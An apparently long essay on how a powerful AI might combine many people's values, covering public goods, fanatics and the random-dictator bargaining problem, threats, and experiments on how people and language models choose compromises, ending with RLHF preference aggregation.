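These results do not rule out success for an AI that already knows what everyone values. It could offer a contract only to people who are sure to accept it, so even the version that needs every signature might work. But Forethought points out that someone who expects such an offer could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about consensium. She would then be sure to refuse, so the AI would leave her out. The others would provide what she originally wanted, but if everyone altered their minds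 this way, nobody would be left to contribute.

The designer could announce beforehand that the deal must include everyone who ever valued the good. An owner who changed her values would then make the deal fail instead of enjoying the good for free. But people might change their values before the announcement, so each side would race to commit first. A tax based on people's values at some past date would avoid this race, since nobody could escape the tax by changing their values later.

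### Social norms

People also contribute to shared projects because they want praise, fear disapproval or think of themselves as cooperative. The prediction that everyone will keep her money is too pessimistic. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) describes 12 experiments that Marwell and Ames published in 1981, in which groups contributed less than would have been best for them, but much more than nothing.

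Forethought doubts that norms could get galaxy owners to make consensium. Social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and Milton Friedman observed that it was much weaker in large, impersonal societies. In the first model, a community of a thousand people would only break even by making consensium, and in the second it would be five million times too small to break even.

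Norms are also hard to direct. People may end up with a norm that demands the wrong size of contribution or serves a goal nobody would have chosen, and norms are difficult to renegotiate if the punishments become too harsh. Even without a law, someone who doesn't value the good has to contribute or put up with her neighbours' disapproval, and nobody has asked for her consent.

Forethought adds an argument from *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that very distant agents may reason so much like us that our choices are evidence about theirs. If someone moves a dollar to a good that these agents also value, she has reason to expect many of them to do the same, so even a dictator might buy consensium, and free-riding would make no sense. The effect depends on whether people accept this way of making decisions, and the paper's authors disagree about how large it would be.

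### When coordination changes nothing, or not enough

Agreements to fund shared goods work by making those goods effectively cheaper for each person. They don't influence people who give a fixed fraction of their money to moral causes whatever the price. Someone who spends 5% of $10,000 on shared goods pays $500 with or without the agreement. Forethought thinks many people behave like this now, because donors rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that charities achieve more than they thought.

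A person might spend this way if her priorities came from an internal bargain between a part of her that cares about private goods and a part that cares about moral ones. If the two parts have equal standing and the same logarithmic utility, the Nash product is largest when each gets a fixed share of the budget. But the moral part then values only what she herself spends. As Forethought points out, this makes her giving more like a private good, since other people's donations don't satisfy that part of her.

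With other preferences, spreading resources widely helps only if people can also coordinate. Suppose each person's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is the number of galaxies she devotes to herself and *g* is the total devoted to the shared good. Forethought's equations give these results for a hundred galaxies:

| Who controls the galaxies | Galaxies for the shared good |
|---|---|
| 100 people, separately | 0.01 |
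| One dictator | About 1 |
| 100 people, jointly | 50 |

The dictator gives more than the hundred people do when acting separately because her private wants are closer to being satisfied. The hundred people own one galaxy each, so they still have better uses for nearly all of it.

A dictator can even fund more of the shared good than a group that coordinates perfectly. Let each person's utility be her private galaxies, up to a limit of one, plus 0.05 for each shared galaxy. A dictator with a hundred galaxies keeps one and gives 99 to the shared good. If ten people hold the hundred galaxies and act together, a galaxy given to the shared good adds only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to their total utility, while each person's first private galaxy adds 1. Each therefore keeps one, and the shared good gets 90. This is hardly an argument for dictatorship, since the other nine galaxies go to nine people who would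 otherwise have no private galaxies. So the amount spent on the shared good is a poor measure of how well an arrangement serves everyone.

People must also have some values in common to gain from an agreement, but if all their values are the same, they don't need one. One commenter on *Moral public goods* doubts that donors today really share the wish for a world without extreme poverty. If they did, the commenter argues, governments would coordinate on aid as they do on pollution or arms control, though the commenter later admitted to having forgotten the World Bank. People may instead want to be seen as good, if only by themselves. That satisfaction comes from choosing to give, so a tax can't provide it.

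### The nationalist and the shared good nobody should want

People may share some values with everyone and more with a smaller group. Forethought describes a range of goods, from copies of oneself, to societies of one's own nation or culture, to whatever is best impartially. A group can form around any good in this range, and the largest group doesn't always offer the best deal.

Take a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of herself, 0.01 if it benefits her nation and 0.0001 if it goes to consensium. There are ten billion people, and a billion of them, including her, share her nationalism. If each nationalist gives one unit to the nation, she gets 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 million in value. If all ten billion people each give one unit to consensium, she gets 1 million. Both are far better than the 1 she would get by spending her own unit on copies, but she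 prefers the nation. She would switch to consensium only if fewer than 1% of people shared her nationalism.

In general, she prefers the smaller group's good if the group's size multiplied by the value she places on that good exceeds the same product for the larger group. Making the whole population bigger doesn't change her choice if her nation's share stays the same. Forethought seems to overlook this in another example, where ten people from ten nations value national glory at 0.8 and hedonium at 0.11. They choose hedonium, which brings each of them 1.1. Forethought then adds a second person from each nation and expects everyone to switch to glory. But glory would now bring each person 1.6, and hedonium would bring each person 2.2. She would prefer glory only if at least three of the twenty people came from her nation, which would bring her 2.4 or more.

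If most people make such choices, they will divide the universe among nations and pool resources within each one. They may do very well by their own standards, but someone who hoped coordination would lead people to the impartially best use of resources will have more reason for disappointment. Even agreement among all humans might not satisfy her. Forethought worries that humans would fund societies of happy humans when other kinds of mind could get far more joy or freedom from the same resources. It is somewhat reassured by the possibility that, if there are objective moral truths, many people will give them at least a little weight, which is all this kind of agreement needs.

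A good that everyone values can also be worthless or bad. People might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, or to punish wrongdoers far too severely. If the preserves are worthless and the punishment is harmful, it would have been better if everyone had kept making copies of themselves. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It also mentions that when a group can act together, an extortionist can threaten it with something that all its members hate.

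In these cases, voluntary contracts offer much less protection than they seem to. Suppose 900,000 of the million galaxy owners freely agree to devote their galaxies to punishment, and each such galaxy is worth 0.001 to each person who signed and −0.001 to each of the other 100,000 owners. Each of those 100,000 keeps her own galaxy, which is worth 1 to her, but loses 900 because of the punishment galaxies. She ends up at −899, even though nobody has taxed her or interfered with her property.

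## Fanatics and heretics: values about what happens to other people

The 100,000 owners who hated the punishment galaxies lost because they cared about what happened outside their own galaxies. An AI that bargained on everyone's behalf could take their objections into account before anyone built anything. How much this would help them depends on what happens if the bargaining fails.

In the parliamentary version of extrapolated volition, each person has a delegate who knows what she would want after reflection. The delegates bargain over what the AI should do, then vote. If they can't agree, they expect a lottery to pick one of them, who then decides everything. Bargaining theorists call this disagreement point the *random dictator*.

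### A parliament with a lottery

The parliament began as a way for one person to act when she is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) imagined that each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism would act mostly in her own interest. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on other matters to win the one they care about most, so she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks.

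In an ordinary vote, the egoist delegates would never have to concede anything, because they hold 90% of the seats. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so a less popular option can't win by chance. Because the delegates don't know this, they bargain seriously with minorities.

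Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the lottery *proportional chances voting* and recommend it to protect against the tyranny of the majority. A single vote gives an option some chance of winning, so every delegate has a reason to talk small groups out of voting for something terrible. They object to the name "random dictator" because delegates bargain before they vote, and the winning ballot may be for a compromise.

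An informal proposal from 2010 applies the lottery to people. Each person gets an AI with their utility function, and on a set date a supervising process picks one of these AIs at random to take over the universe. Until then the AIs negotiate, and if they all agree on a plan, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. Everyone has the same chance, and nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. The Arbital version mentioned earlier uses Bostrom's parliament instead.

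This seems fair for ordinary disagreements. If five people want libraries and five want gardens, the lottery gives each side an even chance of getting everything, and they can agree on an even split instead.

### What a fanatic can demand

In 2023 Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, pointed out that this lottery rewards people who want to hurt others. In his thought experiment, a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer, and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

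Let *f* be the fraction of people who are fanatics. We can set a heretic's utility at 0 if nobody builds the AI, and let *g* be what she gains if the lottery picks another heretic. If it picks a fanatic, she loses *L*. Without an agreement, she can therefore expect

(1 − *f*)*g* − *fL*.

This falls below zero once *L* exceeds (1 − *f*)*g*/*f*, which is about *g*/*f* when fanatics are rare. If one person in a million is a fanatic and *g* is 1, the threshold is about a million. That is a very large loss, but a superintelligent AI would use all its ingenuity and all the resources within reach to make things as bad for her as possible.

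If *L* is ten million, the lottery is worth about −9 to each heretic, so her delegate should accept any settlement better than that, including many that are much worse than having no AI.

The settlements the fanatics would accept depend on what they want. If they care mainly that no heretic escapes, they may prefer a certain but lesser punishment to a one-in-a-million chance of the greatest one. If their satisfaction rises in proportion to the harm, they will insist on a certain harm of at least 10. The heretics could just about accept that too, provided they kept their gain of 1 from the AI, which would leave them at about −9.

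Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment shows how bad the settlement could be. For each heretic, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds designed to make her care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. Her delegate would still vote for this if the AI could think of something sufficiently worse. The fanatics might also divide their opponents. If half of the heretics are willing to convert, the fanatics can offer to spare them in return for their votes to punish the rest.

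With Bostrom's trick, the heretics would concede all this to avoid a punishment that was never going to happen. The parliament actually chooses the most popular option, so one vote in a million for the greatest punishment would lose. But the delegates believe it chooses by lottery, so most of them vote for the lesser punishment, which wins.

Newberry and Ord argue that a moral theory can't gain more sway in the parliament simply by treating more situations as high-stakes. That may be true of the theory's own stakes, but the fanatics' power comes from how much the heretics have to lose. The problem is also much less likely to arise inside one person. Someone may be torn between egoism and utilitarianism, but neither theory treats the suffering of the other's adherents as good. Among billions of people, some probably do want others to suffer.

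They needn't be religious. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff assumes everyone would protect animals if they understood the facts. When he learns that many people would still choose to eat meat, he wants them punished. A parliament with a lottery would give Jeff more influence than a large number of people like Todd.

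### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on the Arbital page. In his example, 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather get nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm.

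He calls this more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement extrapolated volition, which he says probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway.

His calculation gives the most that the 1% could take, and a particular bargaining rule might give them less. Suppose they would be as happy to own everything as to create Hell, and the delegates maximize a Nash product with one factor for each person:

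| Badness of Hell (Heaven = 1) | Others' expected utility from the lottery | Most they would give up | Fanatics' share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% | 1.5% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | Everything | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | Everything | 100% |

On Yudkowsky's figures, the fanatics get only twice their share of the population, which is unfair but far short of taking all the future's resources. They take everything only when Hell is about 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Hell is even worse, the heretics have no more resources to offer, and the fanatics can demand some actual punishment.

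### Are fanatics too rare to matter?

One reply is that no outcome can be bad enough to make the lottery worse than no AI. If utility has a lower limit, *L* can't grow forever, and the lottery is worse only when *f* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the worst outcome is just as bad as the best is good, fanatics would have to make up more than half of the population. If it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1% of the population is enough.

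A lower limit also rules out Cederborg's most extreme settlement. A heretic who considers the lesser punishment almost as bad as the greatest one would rather take her one-in-a-million chance of the greatest. But she could still face smaller demands, and in a small group the bad outcome doesn't have to be extreme. If one person in five is a sadist, the others' expected value falls to zero when the sadist's preferred outcome is four times as bad for them as the good outcome is good.

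A person's capacity for pain may not determine how low the limit is. People might design future minds whose worst suffering is no more intense than their greatest happiness, whereas evolved animals may be capable of suffering far more intense than their greatest happiness. But an AI trying to hurt someone could target anything she cares about, including minds it had built for that purpose.

Another reply is that the parliament represents people as they would be after reflection, when nobody would still want eternal torture. This seems right for many people. If someone wants heretics punished only because she thinks a god commands it, she may change her mind when she learns that no such god exists. Cederborg answers that the wish may be a basic value, which no fact could correct. Such a value would combine two common feelings, that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that anyone who lets them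 off is also to blame.

Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics now, and reflection changes the minds of 99.99% of them. One person in a million would still be a fanatic, or about 8,000 in a world of eight billion. The loss needed to make the lottery worse than no AI rises from 99 times *g* to about a million times *g*. This is a big improvement if losses have a limit, but if they have none, the problem is solved only if no fanatics remain.

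The replies therefore work much better together than separately. If *L* is at most 1,000 times *g* and one person in a million is a fanatic, a heretic's expected loss from the lottery is only about a thousandth of *g*, so the fanatics can't extract much. Both assumptions may well be true, but nobody knows either number, and the designers don't have to gamble on them because they could choose a different disagreement point.

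### Where should the bargaining start?

If the designers drop the lottery and let the majority win, 51% of people could do anything they liked to the other 49%, even if the majority barely cared and the minority was desperate.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several disagreement points for bargains between moral theories. One gives each party its worst available outcome. Another is the random dictator, and a third is an outcome fixed from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing.

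The table compares these options, and two kinds of equal division, for a population with 1% fanatics, *g* = 1 and *L* = 10,000, assuming that harm is proportional to the resources used to cause it and that anyone who owns a share is physically safe inside it.

| What happens without agreement | Heretic who cares only about her own fate | Heretic who cares about suffering anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each party gets its worst outcome | −10,000 | −10,000 |
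| Random dictator | −99.01 | −99.01 |
| Equal shares, used freely | 0.99 | −99.01 |
| Nobody builds the AI | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, with a ban on harm | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Starting from each party's worst outcome is even more dangerous than the lottery. Equal shares protect a heretic who cares only about what happens to her, but they do nothing for one who cares about what happens to everybody. For the second heretic, a 1% chance that the fanatics control everything is as bad as the certainty that they control 1% of everything. A paperclip maximizer is indifferent between a contest and a guaranteed share in the same way, except that it cares about paperclips and she cares about suffering.

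Charitable giving is a parallel case. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* discusses donors who divide their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. It makes most sense when the charities don't undo each other's work, which is far from true of fanatics and heretics who can each use their share as they like.

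If the bargaining starts from a world without the AI, nobody can end up worse off than in that world, but spite can still win someone a larger share. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can make 20 cakes. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic counts every cake she gets as a gain, and every cake a heretic gets as an equal loss. Without torturing anyone, they could give her 11 cakes and each heretic one, which would leave her 2 better off and each heretic 1 better off. She won't agree to any division that gives her less than half of the cakes, because she would then lose more from the heretics' cakes than she gained from her own.

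Cederborg argues that among billions of people, such a deal may not exist. Suppose Bob thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish Dave. He would consider an AI that spares Dave unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave would rather have no AI than be punished. If both demands are absolute, any powerful AI will be unacceptable to one of them, however much the other eight billion people would gain.

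Bob might drop his demand on reflection, especially as he already lives in a world where Dave goes unpunished and already trades with people like Dave. The delegates could also avoid the problem by creating an AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to. Cederborg replies that for Bob, creating such an AI would itself be the offence. He also points out that the problem persists if even one person like Bob remains.

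Even if the designers ignored people who refuse every offer, people almost as stubborn as Bob would dominate the result, because they would agree only in return for enormous concessions. Very powerful parties could cause a similar problem. A government that can get its way by force won't accept a deal that is worse for it than fighting, whatever disagreement point the designers choose.

A weighted sum of utilities has no disagreement point, so a lone fanatic has little power. If the AI scores each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, and weights everyone equally, one fanatic in a million can't outweigh all the heretics she wants to hurt. But a hostile majority can still get its way. Suppose 99% of people would each gain 0.02 from tormenting the other 1%, who would each fall from 1 to 0. Averaged over everyone, the gain is 0.0198 and the loss is 0.01, so the AI torments the minority.

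Cederborg's own remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her wellbeing or she approves of the AI considering it. Fanatics could then no longer vote to have heretics punished, so heretics would have no reason to bargain with them about it.

He illustrates the difference with a man who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't, and they all feel equally strongly. An AI that does what the group wants would change him, but one that follows Cederborg's rule would leave him alone.

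This seems a sensible protection for people the AI represents, although concern for someone's wellbeing can also be an excuse to interfere in her life. It is less clear what the rule does for those who have no delegates, such as animals and minds that someone might later create inside her own galaxies.

### Suffering inside a share

Suppose two owners have 50 galaxies each. The first is a welfarist who cares about suffering wherever it occurs, and the second is indifferent to it. The second owner's favourite use of a galaxy is worth 1 to her but involves a great deal of suffering, so the welfarist values it at −10. A painless process that produces the same kind of thing would be worth 0.9 to the second owner and 0 to the welfarist. The welfarist values her own favourite use of a galaxy at 1.

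| Arrangement | Welfarist | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, no deal | −450 | 50 |
| Separate shares, Nash bargain | 0 | 90 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 100 | 0 |
| Separate shares, suffering banned | 50 | 45 |

If the owners may use their shares as they like, the welfarist does very badly. The second owner would accept the painless process in return for about 5.6 galaxies, since 0.9 × 55.6 is about 50. But the welfarist, who cares most about the outcome, gains so much from a deal that under the Nash solution she gives up all 50 of her galaxies and has nothing left to spend on what she values.

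An AI that maximizes a weighted sum goes to the other extreme and gives the welfarist everything, because her use of the resources adds slightly more to the total than the painless process does.

A ban on creating suffering leaves both owners with most of what their shares could provide. The second owner loses 5, and the ban spares the welfarist a loss of 500. In this example, division works well only if the owners' rights exclude the right to create suffering. The welfarist also has a good claim to such a ban that doesn't depend on her own feelings, because the beings who would suffer have interests too and nobody consulted them.

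The ban is harder to justify if suffering is an essential part of what someone values. The deep ecologists want wild planets, where animals starve and eat each other. If the welfarists could ban all suffering, the ecologists would keep their planets but could not leave them wild. They might not consider a planet of Tomasik's robot animals wild.

### What a majority might ban

People who can ban torture can also ban things they merely find unpleasant. Forethought raised this worry about majority rule, and owning a share of the resources doesn't remove it if the majority also makes the law.

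Suppose a minority owns 10 of the hundred galaxies and wants to fill them with hedonium, but the majority finds hedonium creepy and bans it. If the minority values a galaxy of hedonium at 1 and its best legal alternative at only 0.01, the ban cuts the value of its share from 10 to 0.1, even though it still owns all 10 galaxies. The more specific a group's ideal is, the more easily a ban can destroy most of the value of its share.

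The minority could offer the majority some of its galaxies in exchange for an exemption. If the majority's dislike is very slight, almost any offer would leave both sides better off. But the minority would give up as many as 9.9 galaxies rather than accept the ban, and under the Nash solution it gives up about half of its share. So the majority can gain from banning something it hardly minds. The majority might also refuse every offer, since people dislike trading moral rules for money.

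When the law forbids hedonium, its supporters have to give up resources to be allowed to make it, just as the welfarist had to give up resources to stop suffering when the law permitted it. Trade can improve on either rule, but the rule determines which side has to compensate the other.

The AI could limit bans to acts that have a victim. It would forbid an owner to create minds that suffer, but it wouldn't stop her from doing something that only offends the neighbours. On most views, this rule gives the right answer for torture and hedonium. It would still leave some disputes unresolved, because people may disagree about which minds can suffer, and some would count a life without freedom as harm even if the person living it were happy.

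Another way would be to ban only what nearly everyone would want to ban after reflection, similar to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. A few fanatics couldn't block a ban on torture, as Bob could if everyone had a veto, and a bare majority couldn't outlaw hedonium. But the welfarists might then fail to protect wild animals, if enough people still loved wilderness after reflection.

### Threats

Unlike a fanatic, who sincerely wants to cause harm, someone who makes a threat may be interested in harm only as a way to get something else. The owner in the earlier example might be happy with the painless process but say she will create suffering unless the welfarist gives her some galaxies. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, but here the welfarist would have been better off if the other owner had never been able to contact her.

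MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as a serious obstacle to reaching a good future through bargaining. Even if nobody carries them out, threats move resources from people who want to prevent something to people willing to threaten it. The harm is much greater if some threats fail and the people who made them carry them out. They might do so to make their next threat believable, or because they had built an AI bound to follow through.

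How much executed threats matter depends on how heavily a view weighs bad things against good ones. Suppose that 99% of resources go to something good and 1% to carrying out threats. If a galaxy of the bad thing cancels out one galaxy of the good thing, the future achieves 0.99 − 0.01 = 98% of its possible value. If it cancels out 99 galaxies, the future is worth nothing. If it cancels out 1,000, the future is worth about −9 times its possible value, and someone with this view would prefer an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that even a small risk of executed threats could cancel much of the expected benefit of letting groups bargain.

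People could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If everyone believed them, nobody would have a reason to threaten them, but someone who thought they were bluffing might still make a threat and then carry it out. Another suggestion is to have each delegate treat anything worse than no deal as equal to no deal. A threat to do something worse wouldn't influence her, but she would also have no reason to prevent it. This approach doesn't help against real fanatics, because the harm they want to cause is part of what happens without a deal.

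A ban on harm seems more promising if the AI can enforce it, because an owner who can't create suffering can't credibly threaten to. But the ban would have to cover everything that anyone strongly objects to, or people could make threats with whatever was still legal. For example, someone with no interest in nature could buy the last wild planet and demand something in return for not paving it. To prevent this, the AI would have to ban paving planets, even for people who sincerely want to pave them.

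## Experiments: how people and trained models combine conflicting preferences

An AI that enforced a ban on harm would still have to weigh the values the ban didn't cover. The arguments so far for adding up utilities or multiplying gains rest on axioms and imagined bargains, but researchers have also asked ordinary people which result looks like the better compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the two rules directly in *Intuitions of Compromise* and knew of only one earlier experiment on the question.

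### Adding or multiplying

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of 33 people. Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, made visits cheaper or lengthened lives. Participants then picked the "best compromise". One scenario, about the average cost of a medical visit, included these two proposals:

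| | First group saves | Second group saves | Third group saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Someone who adds up the savings chooses the unequal proposal, and someone who multiplies them chooses the equal one. The remaining proposal scored lower than both under either rule.

To find such cases, Moore and colleagues generated every set of three proposals in which each group gains 1, 51 or 101. The two rules lead to different choices in only 162 of the 19,657 sets. The researchers tested 18 of these 162, along with control scenarios in which both rules lead to the same choice.

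The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only the 20% who answered all 13 questions in a chart-reading test could take part. The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants. One version showed a bar chart on which the proposal with the largest sum covers the largest area. Another showed three-dimensional boxes, where the proposal with the largest product has the largest volume. The third showed both charts, and the fourth showed only the numbers.

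| Participants saw | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the other one | Agreed with both rules in control scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

People who saw the area chart preferred the product most strongly, although that chart makes the sum's proposal look biggest. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew the gains at random from 1 to 101.

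It is less clear that people were following the product rule itself. When shown only numbers, 42% chose the right answer in the control scenarios, not much better than the 33% they would get by guessing. Someone looking for the most even proposal would choose the equal one in the table without multiplying anything. Moore and colleagues don't think participants multiplied in their heads.

The researchers also tested a rule that adds up the gains and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. People preferred the product rule's proposal wherever the two rules differed. But when the penalty had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, the rules agreed in every scenario, so the results don't show which rule describes people better at those weights.

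Concern for the worst-off group is another possible explanation. When gains can only be 1, 51 or 101, a proposal that leaves any group with 1 has a product of at most 10,201, while one that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651. In these scenarios, the proposal with the higher product therefore never has a lower minimum. The random numbers allow a better test because the proposal with the highest product is sometimes not the one with the largest minimum gain. In those cases, Moore and colleagues report a strong preference for the highest product.

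The answer also depends on what counts as a gain. The scenarios describe only improvements, so multiplying them makes having no proposal the disagreement point. Suppose each group already had something worth 100 on the same scale, and we multiplied the totals instead. The unequal proposal would score 101 × 201 × 201, or about 4.1 million, and the equal one 151³, or about 3.4 million. Choosing the highest product would then also select the unequal proposal.

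Moore and colleagues applied both rules, the sum and the product, to three existing collections of moral judgements. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, 3 of 291, and 89 of 12,600. (They give the first as 15%, but the counts make it 1.5%.) In one case, which combined five countries' preferences about whom a self-driving car should save, the sum gave priority to saving more lives, while the product gave priority to saving humans over animals.

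These participants spent about six minutes dividing small benefits among strangers. They gave stated preferences, which might differ substantially from their extrapolated volition. The scenarios also didn't involve conflicting moral views, because every group wanted cheaper or quicker care. Such judgements can be unstable too. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) describes studies in which people's views of a fair division depended on how researchers framed the question and whether people saw the whole allocation. Still, if an AI had to win people's consent before it acted, these participants' answers give some reason to expect objections to a plain sum.

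### Language models as judges

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. When given no description of the two rules, a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the proposal with the largest product in 63 of 72 responses and never chose the one with the largest sum. Claude 3 Opus chose the proposal with the largest product in 67 of 72. But in the control scenarios, where both rules recommend the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 responses and Claude 3 Opus in only 18. GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when the researchers asked for it, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Like some of the human participants, the models may have been picking whichever proposal looked most even.

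Researchers have mostly tested later models on other tasks. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assign questions to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. The researchers treated each assignment as a job opportunity for the smaller model that received it. On a scale where 1 means that every smaller model gets the same number of jobs, the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82.

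Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean utilitarian. That seems overstated, because a simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients scored 122 on their measure of success per unit of cost, and none of the models reached 70. Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models on the product of fairness and efficiency.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models divide goods, and finds that they differ mainly over equitability, which means that everyone values their own share equally highly. The models chose an equitable division only when it was also envy-free, meaning nobody preferred someone else's share. These results give little reason to trust an AI without further training to compromise as people would.

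### Voting inside a trained agent

Before these tests, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had trained simple agents to act on two moral theories at once, using small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the "double" version, a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley hits two others, or push a large man in front of it, which harms only him.

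The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and considers pushing much worse than switching. If ten people are on the track, the scores are:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is not the best option under either theory, but it is nearly as good as pushing under the first and fairly close in value to doing nothing under the second.

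In what Ecoffet and Lehman call *Nash voting*, each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, which is the designers' confidence in the theory, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.6, the deontological theory has 0.4, and each has one vote. If the utilitarian theory puts its whole vote on pushing, pushing has a total of 0.6. The deontological theory can lower that to 0.2 by voting against pushing, or give switching a total of 0.4, but however it divides its vote, pushing still beats switching. The theory with more credence can therefore win without compromising. If we reverse the credences, the agent does nothing.

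Nash voting is named after *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. It doesn't maximize the Nash product. If we take each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the gains are 9 and 0 from pushing, 8 and 3 from switching, and 0 and 4 from doing nothing. Their products are 0, 24 and 0, so switching is Nash's bargaining solution.

Ecoffet and Lehman got compromises from a different scheme, *variance voting*, which leaves no room for tactical voting. The agent takes each theory's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, then adds up the results weighted by credence. If we treat the trolley problem as a single decision, the utilitarian scores for pushing, switching and doing nothing become 0.83, 0.58 and −1.41, and the deontological scores become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. With equal credences, switching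 averages 0.49, while pushing and doing nothing both average less than zero. Switching wins whenever the utilitarian theory's credence is between about 23% and 88%.

Variance voting is a weighted sum with a particular choice of units, so choosing a scale for comparing the theories is still difficult, just as two nations would struggle to agree on one. In another version of the trolley problem, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories reject, and the agent switched tracks less often. The utilitarian theory assigns doomsday such a low value that rescaling shrinks the differences among its other options.

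Nash voting sometimes produced a compromise if the theories trained without knowing which opponent they would face. In these small simulations, the middle option's chances therefore depended on how much each theory could vote tactically as well as on the theories' values.

### One reward model for everyone

Developers of language models combine people's preferences on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which scores each reply. They then train the language model to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

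The usual method assumes that if two replies have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, people prefer the first with probability

*e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂).

Suppose 80% of the raters prefer reply A to reply B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B nine times out of ten. In the pooled ratings, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, and the two groups of raters can't be identified from that score.

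Training then exaggerates the difference when the penalty is weak. If the language model originally produced A and B equally often, the best policy under a penalty of strength β produces them in the ratio *e*^(1.05/β) to 1. When β is 1, A appears 74% of the time, in line with the ratings. When β is 0.1, A appears about 35,000 times as often as B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, calls this effect of strong optimization "preference collapse". A slight difference in weights had a similar effect on the two nations' galaxies.

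Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model trained on pooled ratings must fall short of the best model for a group by some minimum amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the raters falls.

Their first experiment trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the other 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were too long for the minority.

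This is a little surprising, because the groups cared about different things and a sum of their preferences could have served both. If each group always follows its one concern and otherwise picks at random, pooled raters prefer the more positive of two equally long reviews 90% of the time, and the shorter of two equally positive ones 60% of the time. The reward model should therefore favour both qualities, but with more than five times as much weight on tone. If a longer review is even slightly more positive, the model can easily score it above the shorter one that the minority prefers.

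In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to play raters with different tastes and changed the sizes of the groups. They measured how often a single reward model predicted which of two replies each group preferred:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
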